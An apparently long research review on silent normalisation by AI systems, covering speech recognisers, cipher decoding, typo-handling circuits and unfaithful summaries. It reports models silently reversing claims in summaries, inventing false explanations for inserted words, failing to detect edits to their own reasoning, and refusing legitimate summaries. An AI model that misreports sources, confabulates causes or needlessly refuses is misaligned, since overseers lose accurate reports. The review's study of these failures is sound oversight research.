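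Speech recognisers also differ in how much they rely on language patterns. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) distinguishes three generations of recogniser. The oldest maps sound directly to characters. The next, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, learns a language prior from its training transcripts. The newest passes the sound to a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings whose transcripts followed different conventions. As a result, according to Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, the model sometimes keeps a hesitation and sometimes drops it, with no setting to control which. When they tested how well it marked hesitations, repetitions and broken-off words, its F1 score was only 12% in English and 10% in German.

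Whisper evidently already had much of the information needed to transcribe them, but its default style left it out. The team added 27 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, including some that request either a verbatim or a cleaned transcript, and trained only those tokens. The English score rose to 53% and the German score to 79%. Further training brought both above 90%.

Average error rates tend to understate normalisation in documents, and in speech they can also make a deliberate style look like inaccuracy. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and cleaned transcripts of the same speech from AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. The word error rate between the two was 12.1%, although both were correct. This difference in style accounted for about 60% of Whisper's measured error on AMI.

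*Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested conversational English from speakers in India, Indonesia and Latin America. Whisper kept 1.6–7.1% of fillers such as "uh" and "um", and AssemblyAI's commercial system Universal-3-Pro kept 17.6–32.2%. Qwen3-Omni-30B, which contains a full language model, kept 82.5–93.0%. So a recogniser built around a language model does not necessarily clean up speech more than an older one. The conventions a recogniser learned in training may matter more than whether it contains a language model.

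Systems could get many names wrong even when their average error rate looked acceptable. Parakeet, a small recogniser, had word error rates of 13–21% but got only 54–55% of names right. One limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference transcripts, and a person checked only 750 of them. If Gemini had silently corrected any wording, a system that made the same correction would have been marked as accurate.

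Prompting Whisper to transcribe hesitations is an unreliable fix. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that a suitable opening prompt makes Whisper more likely to include them, but often makes it add words that nobody said.

### Dialect and the standard language

A speech recogniser may not expect wording that is normal in a speaker's dialect. African American English, for example, has a habitual "be": "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites earlier findings that this form impairs speech recognition. A recogniser that wrote "she is working" would turn a statement about a habit into one about the present, which could matter in testimony. But researchers cannot tell from a higher error rate whether the errors move towards standard English.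 They would have to count how often each dialect form was transcribed as its standard equivalent and how often as something else.

*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) quotes Whisper's Standard German transcripts of Swiss German conversations. These transcripts don't preserve the speakers' own wording, though many readers would welcome the Standard German. Four of the 16 transcripts also contained a sentence that nobody said in the recording. When a woman described her mother's death, Whisper added the German for "My wife, whom I loved so much".

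### Sentences over silence

Such additions are invention rather than normalisation, but they still come from the language prior and look just as natural in the transcript.

In the best-known study, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without the language disorder aphasia through Whisper. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. Whisper was more likely to invent text for speakers who paused for longer.

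Rates of invented text are far higher for recordings without any speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined what Whisper writes for noises and natural sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them. Zolkepli tested the same version and found that it produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background room noise, 89.9% of 1,168 other non-speech sounds and 97.0% of 600 music clips.

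These figures depend heavily on the recordings and on what counts as an error. If a lone full stop counts, Whisper wrote something for every one of Zolkepli's clips. The figures are also compatible with the 1% from 2024, since most of the 2024 recordings consisted of speech. The rate on silence may matter more to someone transcribing a long surveillance recording.

Training a model to write nothing when no one speaks can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore collected the phrases that Whisper most often invents, such as "thank you for watching", and trained it on both silent clips and synthetic recordings of those phrases. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.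 It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

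## Why do models correct odd wording, and do they notice it?

A model transcribing an image can misread a word, so it is often right to correct an odd one. A model that receives typed text cannot misread it, so its corrections need another explanation. One likely cause is that models can copy a word by its meaning as well as by its tokens, and the meaning does not preserve the spelling. Models rarely mention altered wording unless asked, and even then many do little better than guess.

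### Weighing what was read against what is likely

Suppose a system reads "prbolem" on a page. Either the page really has "prbolem", or it has "problem" and the system misread it. Bayes' rule compares the two possibilities:

P(wording | reading) ∝ P(reading | wording) × P(wording)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(reading | wording) is the chance of getting this reading if the page has that wording, and P(wording) is the language prior. Suppose that "problem" is a million times as common as "prbolem", and that the system misreads "problem" as "prbolem" once in 10,000 times. If it nearly always reads a real "prbolem" correctly, then:

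odds of "problem" against "prbolem" = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

The system should therefore write "problem", which will be right about 99% of the time but wrong on every page that really has "prbolem". This keeps the total number of errors low by concentrating them on the unusual pages.

The result depends on both numbers. On a very clear page, the system might misread "problem" this way only once in a billion times, and the odds would then be 1,000 to 1 in favour of "prbolem". The prior can also change. Look-alike names are more common in the logs of a break-in than in ordinary text. If "billing" were only 1,000 times as likely as "biling" there, a misreading rate of one in 10,000 would favour "biling" by 10 to 1. A system that applied its everyday prior to such a log would correct too much.

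Psychologists use the same formula to explain how people understand sentences, in a theory called noisy-channel comprehension. In 2013 Edward Gibson and colleagues showed that people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, as if a "to" were missing. People are less likely to reinterpret "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", probably because writers drop a word by accident more often than they add one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found the same pattern in ChatGPT, which reinterpreted 92% of the sentences with a missing "to" and 74% of the implausible sentences overall. Vicuna, an open model, did not show the pattern.

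*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applied the formula to sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound acceptable but make no sense. The researchers took the prior from language models and estimated the noise from the number of edits separating each sentence from a sensible one. The resulting probabilities helped predict how strong the illusion was.

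Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues proposed a similar model of memory in 1991. When people recall a quantity or a position, such as where a dot lay inside a circle, their estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = λ × remembered value + (1 − λ) × typical value

The weight λ gets smaller as the memory becomes less precise. This makes estimates more accurate on average but pulls unusual values towards typical ones, much as Bartlett's participants made an unfamiliar story more ordinary.

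### Why correct typed text?

Some models in the Inverse Scaling contest corrected typed sentences that the prompt told them to repeat. Typed text reaches a model as exact characters, so there is no chance of a misreading, and even a strong language prior should not change the copy.

ChatGPT had good reason to reinterpret the candle sentence, because it was asked what the sentence meant and the writer could have made a slip. Similar doubt may affect copying, since a user who asks for a copy might be glad to have typing errors removed. Doubt about the user's wishes is probably one cause among several, because the instruction to read literally did not end silent repairs in Rovai and Rovai's test. The instruction reduced them in the two strongest models but made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, so this doubt is probably a larger cause in strong models than in weak ones.

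Training that rewards clean text is another possible cause, but the evidence is indirect. Instruction-trained models declined more steeply in the Inverse Scaling contest, which suggests that such training contributes, but models without it also corrected the sentences, so it can't be the only cause. A better test would be to give one model the same copying task before and after such training, using a prompt format that suits both versions. Training on people's preferences may also affect what a model keeps in a summary, but that is a separate question.

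A model can also misread text when it has a second task to do. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) asked models what typed sentences meant, sometimes while the models also had to do arithmetic. With the extra task, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to shift towards the plausible reading. They often answered "No" when asked whether an implausible sentence meant what it literally said. The sentences were no harder to read than before, so the noise must have arisen inside the models. The test measured comprehension rather than copying, but an agent that copies from a log while deciding what to do next is also doing two tasks at once.

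### Likely answers are easier to decode

Simple ciphers show how much the language prior can matter even when the input is exact. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "log" into "ybt". Each message has one correct decoding, regardless of how likely that decoding is as English.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The paper attributes this gap to training on next-word prediction, which leads a model to favour likely text even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

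McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It made fewer errors than GPT-4 on both likely and unlikely answers, but its remaining errors were more concentrated on the unlikely ones. GPT-4's error rate was less than twice as high for unlikely answers as for likely ones (87% against 49%), whereas o1-preview's was more than six times as high for the least likely answers as for the most likely (53% against 8%). An overseer who saw only the improved average would miss this.

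The effect also appeared when o1-preview decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words or swapped certain words with their neighbours. It generally wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely, which suggests those cases were harder for it. McCoy and colleagues think the preference for likely text could arise while the model writes its reasoning or while it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. They suggest using ordinary program code for such steps, which doesn't favour likely text.

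Models' errors in deciphering text sometimes look like normalisation. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,358 messages in nine ciphers, each with three solved examples. The models often wrote a synonym of the correct word, which they could not have reached by applying the cipher's rule to each letter. They had evidently decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. Both chat models and reasoning models also often got names wrong.

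Li and colleagues then took the 40 most predictable messages and added noise to the hidden text, so that guessing from meaning would help less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. A program that decoded letter by letter would have done equally well on both versions. However, noise also breaks words into unusual tokens, which are harder for a model to work with, and this may explain some of the fall.

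None of these models is newer than early 2025, and copying is much easier than decoding. Models from 2026 copied thousands of random letters almost perfectly, so they are rarely unsure which letter comes next while copying. The cipher results are most relevant when a model has to transform a record as well as repeat it, for example by converting its format.

### Copying by token and copying by meaning

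Language models use components called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, help with copying. If the source contains "bil" followed by "ing", then when the model writes "bil" in the copy, an induction head finds the earlier "bil" and raises the probability of "ing".

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. They call these concept induction heads, and they call the familiar kind token induction heads. They looked for both in four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using random sequences that ended in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing". A head that acted before the word began and still raised the probability of the word's second token was probably carrying the whole word. The best heads of each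 kind overlapped little.

The researchers then disabled each kind in turn. The results for Llama-2-7b were clear:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Failed | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Much worse |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

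With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it should have copied. It left out "not without pleasure" and changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Replacing "to" with the more usual "on" is silent normalisation. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form. Feucht and colleagues compare the effect to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

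Another experiment suggests why spelling gets lost. The researchers recorded the output of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The heads' output is therefore largely independent of how a word looks in any particular language.

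This is a plausible explanation for what happens to "biling-db-2". The token heads push the output towards "biling". If the model represents "biling" as a form of "billing", the concept heads push towards "billing", and the output depends on which influence is stronger. This would also explain why models leave random strings unchanged, since those strings have no meaning for the concept heads to copy. But the explanation goes beyond the experiments, in which the models paraphrased only after the researchers had disabled many token heads. One could test it by planting misspellings in ordinary text and disabling the concept heads. If the explanation is right, the model should correct fewer of them.

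### How a misspelt word comes to resemble an ordinary one

The account requires the model to treat the pieces of a misspelt word as the ordinary word, and early layers do something similar. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At the last piece, models formed an internal representation of the whole word. The paper then repeated the test on words that typing errors had broken into pieces.

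*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) divides this merging into two steps. Attention heads first carry a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. A feed-forward network, the next part of the layer, then combines that signal with the last piece. The method compares each split word with its single-token form, so it can't be used to test whether the same two steps occur for rare words, technical terms and names that lack such a form, as server names usually do.

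A small experiment in *Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a beginner's project, shows how the merging helps Llama-3.2-1B interpret a misspelt word. The model explained "comptuer" as a computer, but with one attention head in the first layer disabled, it called the word a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Disabling the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos. Later, more systematic tests used only words with their first two letters swapped, so other kinds of error may involve other components.

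Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, searched more widely. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the matching word, "cygnet". They then added stray characters to the definition, as in "a youneg s5wan", and looked for neurons (single values inside a feed-forward network) that became more active. Since a typing error also splits a word into more tokens, they made a third version with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the misspelled one, and subtracted its effect.

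They labelled the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly "typo neurons". Many were in the early layers of Gemma 2 models and the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. All the models also had a substantial number in the middle layers, which process wider context. The table shows how accurately Gemma 2 models named the word after the researchers disabled either the typo neurons or the same number of random ones.

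| Gemma 2 size | Clean text, random neurons disabled | Clean text, typo neurons disabled | One error, random neurons disabled | One error, typo neurons disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 99% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27 billion | 98% | 96% | 94% | 91% |

Disabling typo neurons did more harm than disabling random ones, but the extra harm was almost the same for clean text as for text with an error. In the smallest model, the extra harm was 14 percentage points for both. Tsuji and colleagues therefore suggest that these neurons also help process grammar and word forms. Evidence for attention heads that specialise in typing errors was even weaker. In the 27-billion-parameter model, disabling random heads did more damage than disabling the supposed typo heads.

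Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disrupts. On this evidence, correction seems to be part of ordinary reading, so developers may find it hard to switch off without making a model worse at understanding text.

### Odd words in a model's own output

A model that corrects a word and cannot report doing so is a bigger problem for an overseer than one that could report it if asked. In Lee and colleagues' study of FaithC4 pages, Qwen3-VL-4B's internal states differed between altered and unaltered words, even when the model restored the ordinary spelling. This does not mean that the model can describe the difference.

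*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this gap in 19 open models of roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 100 simple questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each question was run once with each of 101 replacements (100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect"), for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

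Cetoli measured the internal reaction by surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in normal answers, by 0.06 to 0.54, which means the typical probability of a token was about 6% to 42% lower. The comparison is rough, because a sentence with "scarf" in the wrong place is harder to continue whether or not the model has detected anything.

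Three of the 19 models also served as judges. They labelled every model's replies by majority vote, and could give one reply several labels:

| Reaction | Share of replies, by model |
|---|---:|
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

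Across all models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. The models with the strongest internal reactions did not comment most often. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which commented on the wording in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% after a much smaller rise. Larger models did not do consistently better.

Some models corrected an odd word without explaining why it had appeared. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra". Other models invented a cause. Gemma 3 27B explained the word "scarf" by claiming "I was trying to be playful", and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typing error in the user's question. An overseer who asks a model why a strange word appears in a report should therefore not treat the answer as evidence of the cause.

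These swaps should be easier to detect than a model's own normalisation. "Scarf" is very unlikely in place of "the", but a model that changes "biling" to "billing" produces a more likely word, so the change would show up only in a comparison with the source.

### Edits to a model's reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the chains of thought of four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) and asked the models whether anything had changed. Half of the chains of thought were left unaltered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning that the text might have changed, the models did no better than guessing.

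The models did slightly better with a warning, but the improvement was often not statistically significant. This was true for many of the tests on two of the three question sets, even when the researchers had deleted the entire second half of the reasoning. The models also detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they were probably looking for general oddities rather than remembering what they had written.

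In another test, the researchers told the models how they had changed one step and asked them to find it. On one question set, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. Their accuracy was in the low single digits for a paraphrased or deleted step. Paraphrase is the closest of these edits to silent normalisation, because the new wording also fits its surroundings.

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. According to Napa and colleagues, those models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because those are the edits more likely to matter.

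Some commercial models do better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first identified simple preferences that each model held consistently, such as preferring indie games to blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, as if the model had written it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never raised a false alarm. With the most effective prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

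When the inserted text was reasoning, Opus rejected the inserted preference in 48.6% of trials, and in about half of those it still said that the text was its own. This resembles silent normalisation, because Opus returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion. However, Opus may not have detected anything, since a stable preference could have led it to the same answer.

A separate test used ordinary conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the model's turns. When asked, several models could tell original turns from replacements better than chance. When just told to continue, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model that doesn't mention a change may therefore still be able to identify it if asked.

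A model can correctly judge whether it wrote something without recognising its own work. One piece of testing software left hidden tags in some transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its judgement, and removing them changed the results. Some models were also more likely to claim work as their own if it was successful. Warning models in advance improved detection but produced more false alarms, which is a serious drawback if most of a record is genuine.

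### What small open models can show about frontier ones

Most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from open models of modest size, because anyone can disable parts of them and observe the effect. The experiments show that a language model can contain separate routes for tokens and meanings, and that early layers can rebuild words from pieces. Frontier models may well have similar components, since they are also trained to predict the next word, which favours such components. But the experiments can't show how often meaning overrides spelling in a frontier model.

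Increasing a model's size could make it more or less likely to correct odd wording. In Tsuji and colleagues' study, larger models were better at working out what a misspelt definition meant, which a model must do before it can correct a mistake. But the partial recovery on the Inverse Scaling tasks suggests that larger models may also be better at leaving a mistake alone when told to. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words it transcribed, so a strong language prior does not always lead to correction.

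The results on noticing are also hard to generalise to other models. Cetoli tested only models that could fit on a single graphics card, several of them compressed. Napa and colleagues could not include leading commercial models because the companies do not let outsiders insert text into those models' reasoning. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this restriction by placing imitation reasoning in the visible answer, which a model may treat differently from its real reasoning. The higher detection rates for Claude could therefore reflect a more capable model, an easier test, or both.

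## Do summaries keep claims that the model finds wrong or surprising?

Summaries usually keep a source's claims, including surprising ones, but less reliably when the model believes a claim is false. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 language model versions and found that every one was less faithful to such claims. Some models refused or objected openly, while others reported the opposite of the source's claim. In real-world answers about news and summaries of science, the better-documented problems are altered quotations and lost qualifications.

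A summary can't keep the exact wording of its source, but it should preserve the claim, including how firmly the source makes it and what limits the source sets. People also remember the gist of a text longer than its wording, but the changes described here affect the gist itself.

### One document with two possible claims

Zahraei and colleagues built a dataset called FaithConflict from 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, about 264 words long, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One claim is something that models otherwise treat as true, for example that infants should sleep on their backs. The other is something they treat as false, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs. The model has to summarise the document in one sentence, and the measure is the difference between two rates:

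gap = % of believed claims summarised faithfully − % of disbelieved claims summarised faithfully

Ordinary carelessness should lower both rates equally, so a positive gap means the model's beliefs affected its summaries. Of the pairs, 386 concern safety topics (health and scientific misinformation, and prejudice against social groups), 248 concern facts and mathematics, and 306 concern contested subjects such as immigration.

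All 22 versions faithfully summarised at least 94.5% of the believed claims. For disbelieved claims, the rate ranged from 65.2% to 94.3%. The gap between a version's two rates ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

The researchers sorted the summaries into eight types and counted the first two in this table as faithful. The last column is a separate judgement about what someone reading only the summary could notice.

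| Type | Example | Would the reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | Gives a study's conclusion about universal basic income as the study's conclusion | Nothing to notice |
| Report with a disclaimer | Reports that the MMR vaccine causes autism, then notes that this "contradicts established scientific evidence" | Yes |
| Softening | A group "claims to have rigorously confirmed" that nuclear energy is essential for the climate | No |
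| Labelling | The document serves to "falsely legitimize" a claim about the Rwandan genocide | Perhaps, but the judgement may seem to come from the source |
| Added correction | Reports that intelligence is mainly genetic, then calls this an oversimplification | Usually |
| Reframing | Calls a supposed study of Muslims "a fabricated and misleading text" | Yes |
| Refusal | "I can't provide a summary" of a document about race and intelligence | Yes |
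| Silent reversal | A study "found no evidence" that same-sex parents harm children, although the source asserted that they do | No |

Silent reversal is silent normalisation applied to content, and it also occurs with inoffensive claims. On facts and mathematics, GPT-4o silently reversed 6.5% of the disbelieved claims. For example, "a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5" in the source might become "a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4" in the summary.

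### The effect of preference training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimisation then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A further stage may reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematical problems.

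For four models, Zahraei and colleagues could measure the gap after each stage, in percentage points:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6.2% of the claims it disbelieved before preference optimisation and 46.9% afterwards. Softening increased only from 2.3% to 4.9%. These figures come from tests that began with the line "You are a helpful assistant." Without that line, silent reversals rose less, from 3.9% to 27.2%.

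Zahraei and colleagues suspect that faithful summaries of harmful claims are marked as the worse answers in the preference data. Their evidence is mixed. They scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers with the reward model for Tulu 3, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. It usually scored the faithful answer higher even on safety topics, but less often than on contested subjects (78.6% of pairs, compared with 97.4%). Simple factual falsehoods were the only kind of claim for which it usually scored the unfaithful answer higher.

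The team also trained a small model with and without safety examples in its training data. Removing them reduced the gap on safety topics after preference optimisation from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so about four-fifths remained. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points. The paper calls safety training "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on safety topics, which seems too strong for a reduction of this size.

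Reversing the preferences gave better evidence that they matter. The team repeated the preference stage for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a claim the model disbelieved. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The team did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable in other ways.

Within a family, larger models generally had larger gaps, as with Llama-3.1. But size isn't the only factor. Before preference optimisation, Tulu-3 70B had a smaller gap than Tulu-3 8B. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than any Llama model in the test, but its gap was 15.8 points, compared with 26.1 for Llama-3.1 70B.

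### Similar gaps, different dangers

The gap counts a refusal as unfaithful, just like a silent reversal, although an overseer who receives a refusal knows to open the source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of all, 32.3 points, and Tulu-3 70B came close. The two models behaved very differently, as their summaries of disbelieved claims on safety topics show:

| Model | Faithful | Silently reversed | Refused | Other changes | Silently reversed after reasoning |
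|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu-3 70B before preference optimisation | 91% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Tulu-3 70B after preference optimisation | 36% | 47% | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 56% | 27% | 0% | 17% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 15% | 1% | 24% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 1% | 47% | 10% | 0% |

Claude ranks worst in the study on the gap, but an overseer who mainly fears being misled would choose it over every other model in the table. An overseer would miss softened claims as well as silent reversals, because nobody can tell from a softened summary that the source was firmer. About half of GPT-4o's other changes softened the source's claims.

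The last column comes from a second test, which prompted the models to reason step by step before summarising. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, and by their measure it often does. In Llama-3.1 70B, the gap widened from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But the model silently reversed claims about half as often, because it more often softened or openly corrected them instead, which is arguably better for oversight.

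Reasoning had a more troubling effect on Claude, which faithfully summarised only 10.3% of the claims it disbelieved and 42.4% of those it believed. It often failed because it dismissed the document as fabricated, satirical or hypothetical. Readers can easily see such a dismissal in a summary, but it could still do harm. If a log records a real but bizarre incident, a report that calls the log a test or a hoax may persuade the engineer to ignore it.

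### Telling the model to stick to the source

Zahraei and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to report only what the document states, without adding "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". Across 15 models, faithfulness to disbelieved claims rose by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o went from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2% to 97.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 75.5%.

Four models became less faithful when instructed to stick to the source. The clearest case is Gemma-3 12B, which without the instruction often reported prejudiced claims and added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on those topics fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Anyone who tells a model to stick to the source should therefore add that separate, clearly marked objections are welcome.

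The researchers consider prompting insufficient, which is true if the aim is to close the gap in every model. But their detailed results show that it can reduce silent reversals in some models. In tests without the "helpful assistant" line, the instruction cut silent reversals on safety topics from 14.8% to 0.3% in GPT-4o, and from 27.2% to 10.9% in Tulu-3 70B after preference optimisation. It did not help the final version of Tulu-3 8B, whose rate went from 33.7% to 34.5%.

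Asking for near-verbatim extraction of the conclusion, rather than a summary, reduced the gap to between −1.3 and 12.1 points in the open models. Claude's gap grew to 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Without separate figures for refusals and changed conclusions, we can't tell whether Claude refused more often or changed more conclusions.

### Do these results apply to real records?

The templates in FaithConflict are artificial. They present absurd claims in the language of official science, and an attentive human reader might also suspect a mistake or a trick. Zahraei and colleagues therefore tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the summaries counted as unfaithful. Most of these softened the claim, and only two of all 4,592 summaries, with and without reasoning, silently reversed it.

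Even that may overstate the problem, because the judging rules treat "according to the document" as softening if the source states its claim as fact. A careful journalist would write that a Reddit user "claims" a vaccine is dangerous, and an engineer might well prefer "according to the log" to a bare assertion. A single model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged all the summaries. It probably applied the rules correctly, since five people labelled 100 of the summaries using the same rules and their majority verdict matched the model's on 99.

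Logs state things flatly, which makes them more like the templates than like Reddit posts. The more important difference from the templates is that log entries rarely contradict what the model believes. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on contested subjects, where every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the disfavoured claims under the standard prompt. They infer that a model overrides a source only when it has a confident belief of its own. One contested claim doesn't fit this well, that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated, because models presumably reject it. But if the inference is broadly right, most log entries should be fairly safe from being overridden. A transfer of 9,400 gigabytes is surprising, but it doesn't contradict any information the model has about that server.

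A model summarising a record would be most likely to drop or alter entries that conflict with general knowledge or with what it has learned to treat as unacceptable. An agent's record might include a result that seems physically impossible, or a discriminatory rule that the agent really applied. An overseer would need the summary to report both unchanged.

### The case for objecting

A model that passed on every falsehood without comment would also be dangerous, because a reader who asks for a summary of a document about vaccines may act on it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a similar failure. But Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*,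 reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

This is a good argument for adding a disclaimer, but not for silently reversing the claim. Someone who reads that a study "found no evidence" of harm doesn't learn that a document claiming harm exists, so they can't warn anyone about it or ask who wrote it. Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where a user asks the model to report what a source says, and accept that a model should intervene when a user asks what to do.

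Refusing to summarise protects the reader from being misled, but leaves them without a summary. An EBU and BBC guide for AI developers lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault. An overseer with a thousand records to check can't open every one that a model declines to summarise.

### Outdated beliefs and altered quotations

Silent correction also introduces errors when the model is wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, examines how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Some of the errors look like old knowledge overriding newer facts. In May 2025 Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Gemini was also asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, after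 two of them had just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. It replied that none had been stuck and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

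Quotation marks promise the exact words, so an altered quotation is an especially clear breach. Some of the assistants' quotations had no source at all, and others had the right words but the wrong speaker. In these cases, the wording changed:

| Source | Wording in the source | Wording in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trade union leader | "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" |
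| European Parliament | "EU membership criteria are not up for negotiation" | "EU membership criteria remain unmet" |
| Justin Trudeau | "It's a very stupid thing to do" | "stupid trade war" |
| Radio France | "c'était pas" (informal) | "ce n'est pas" (standard) |

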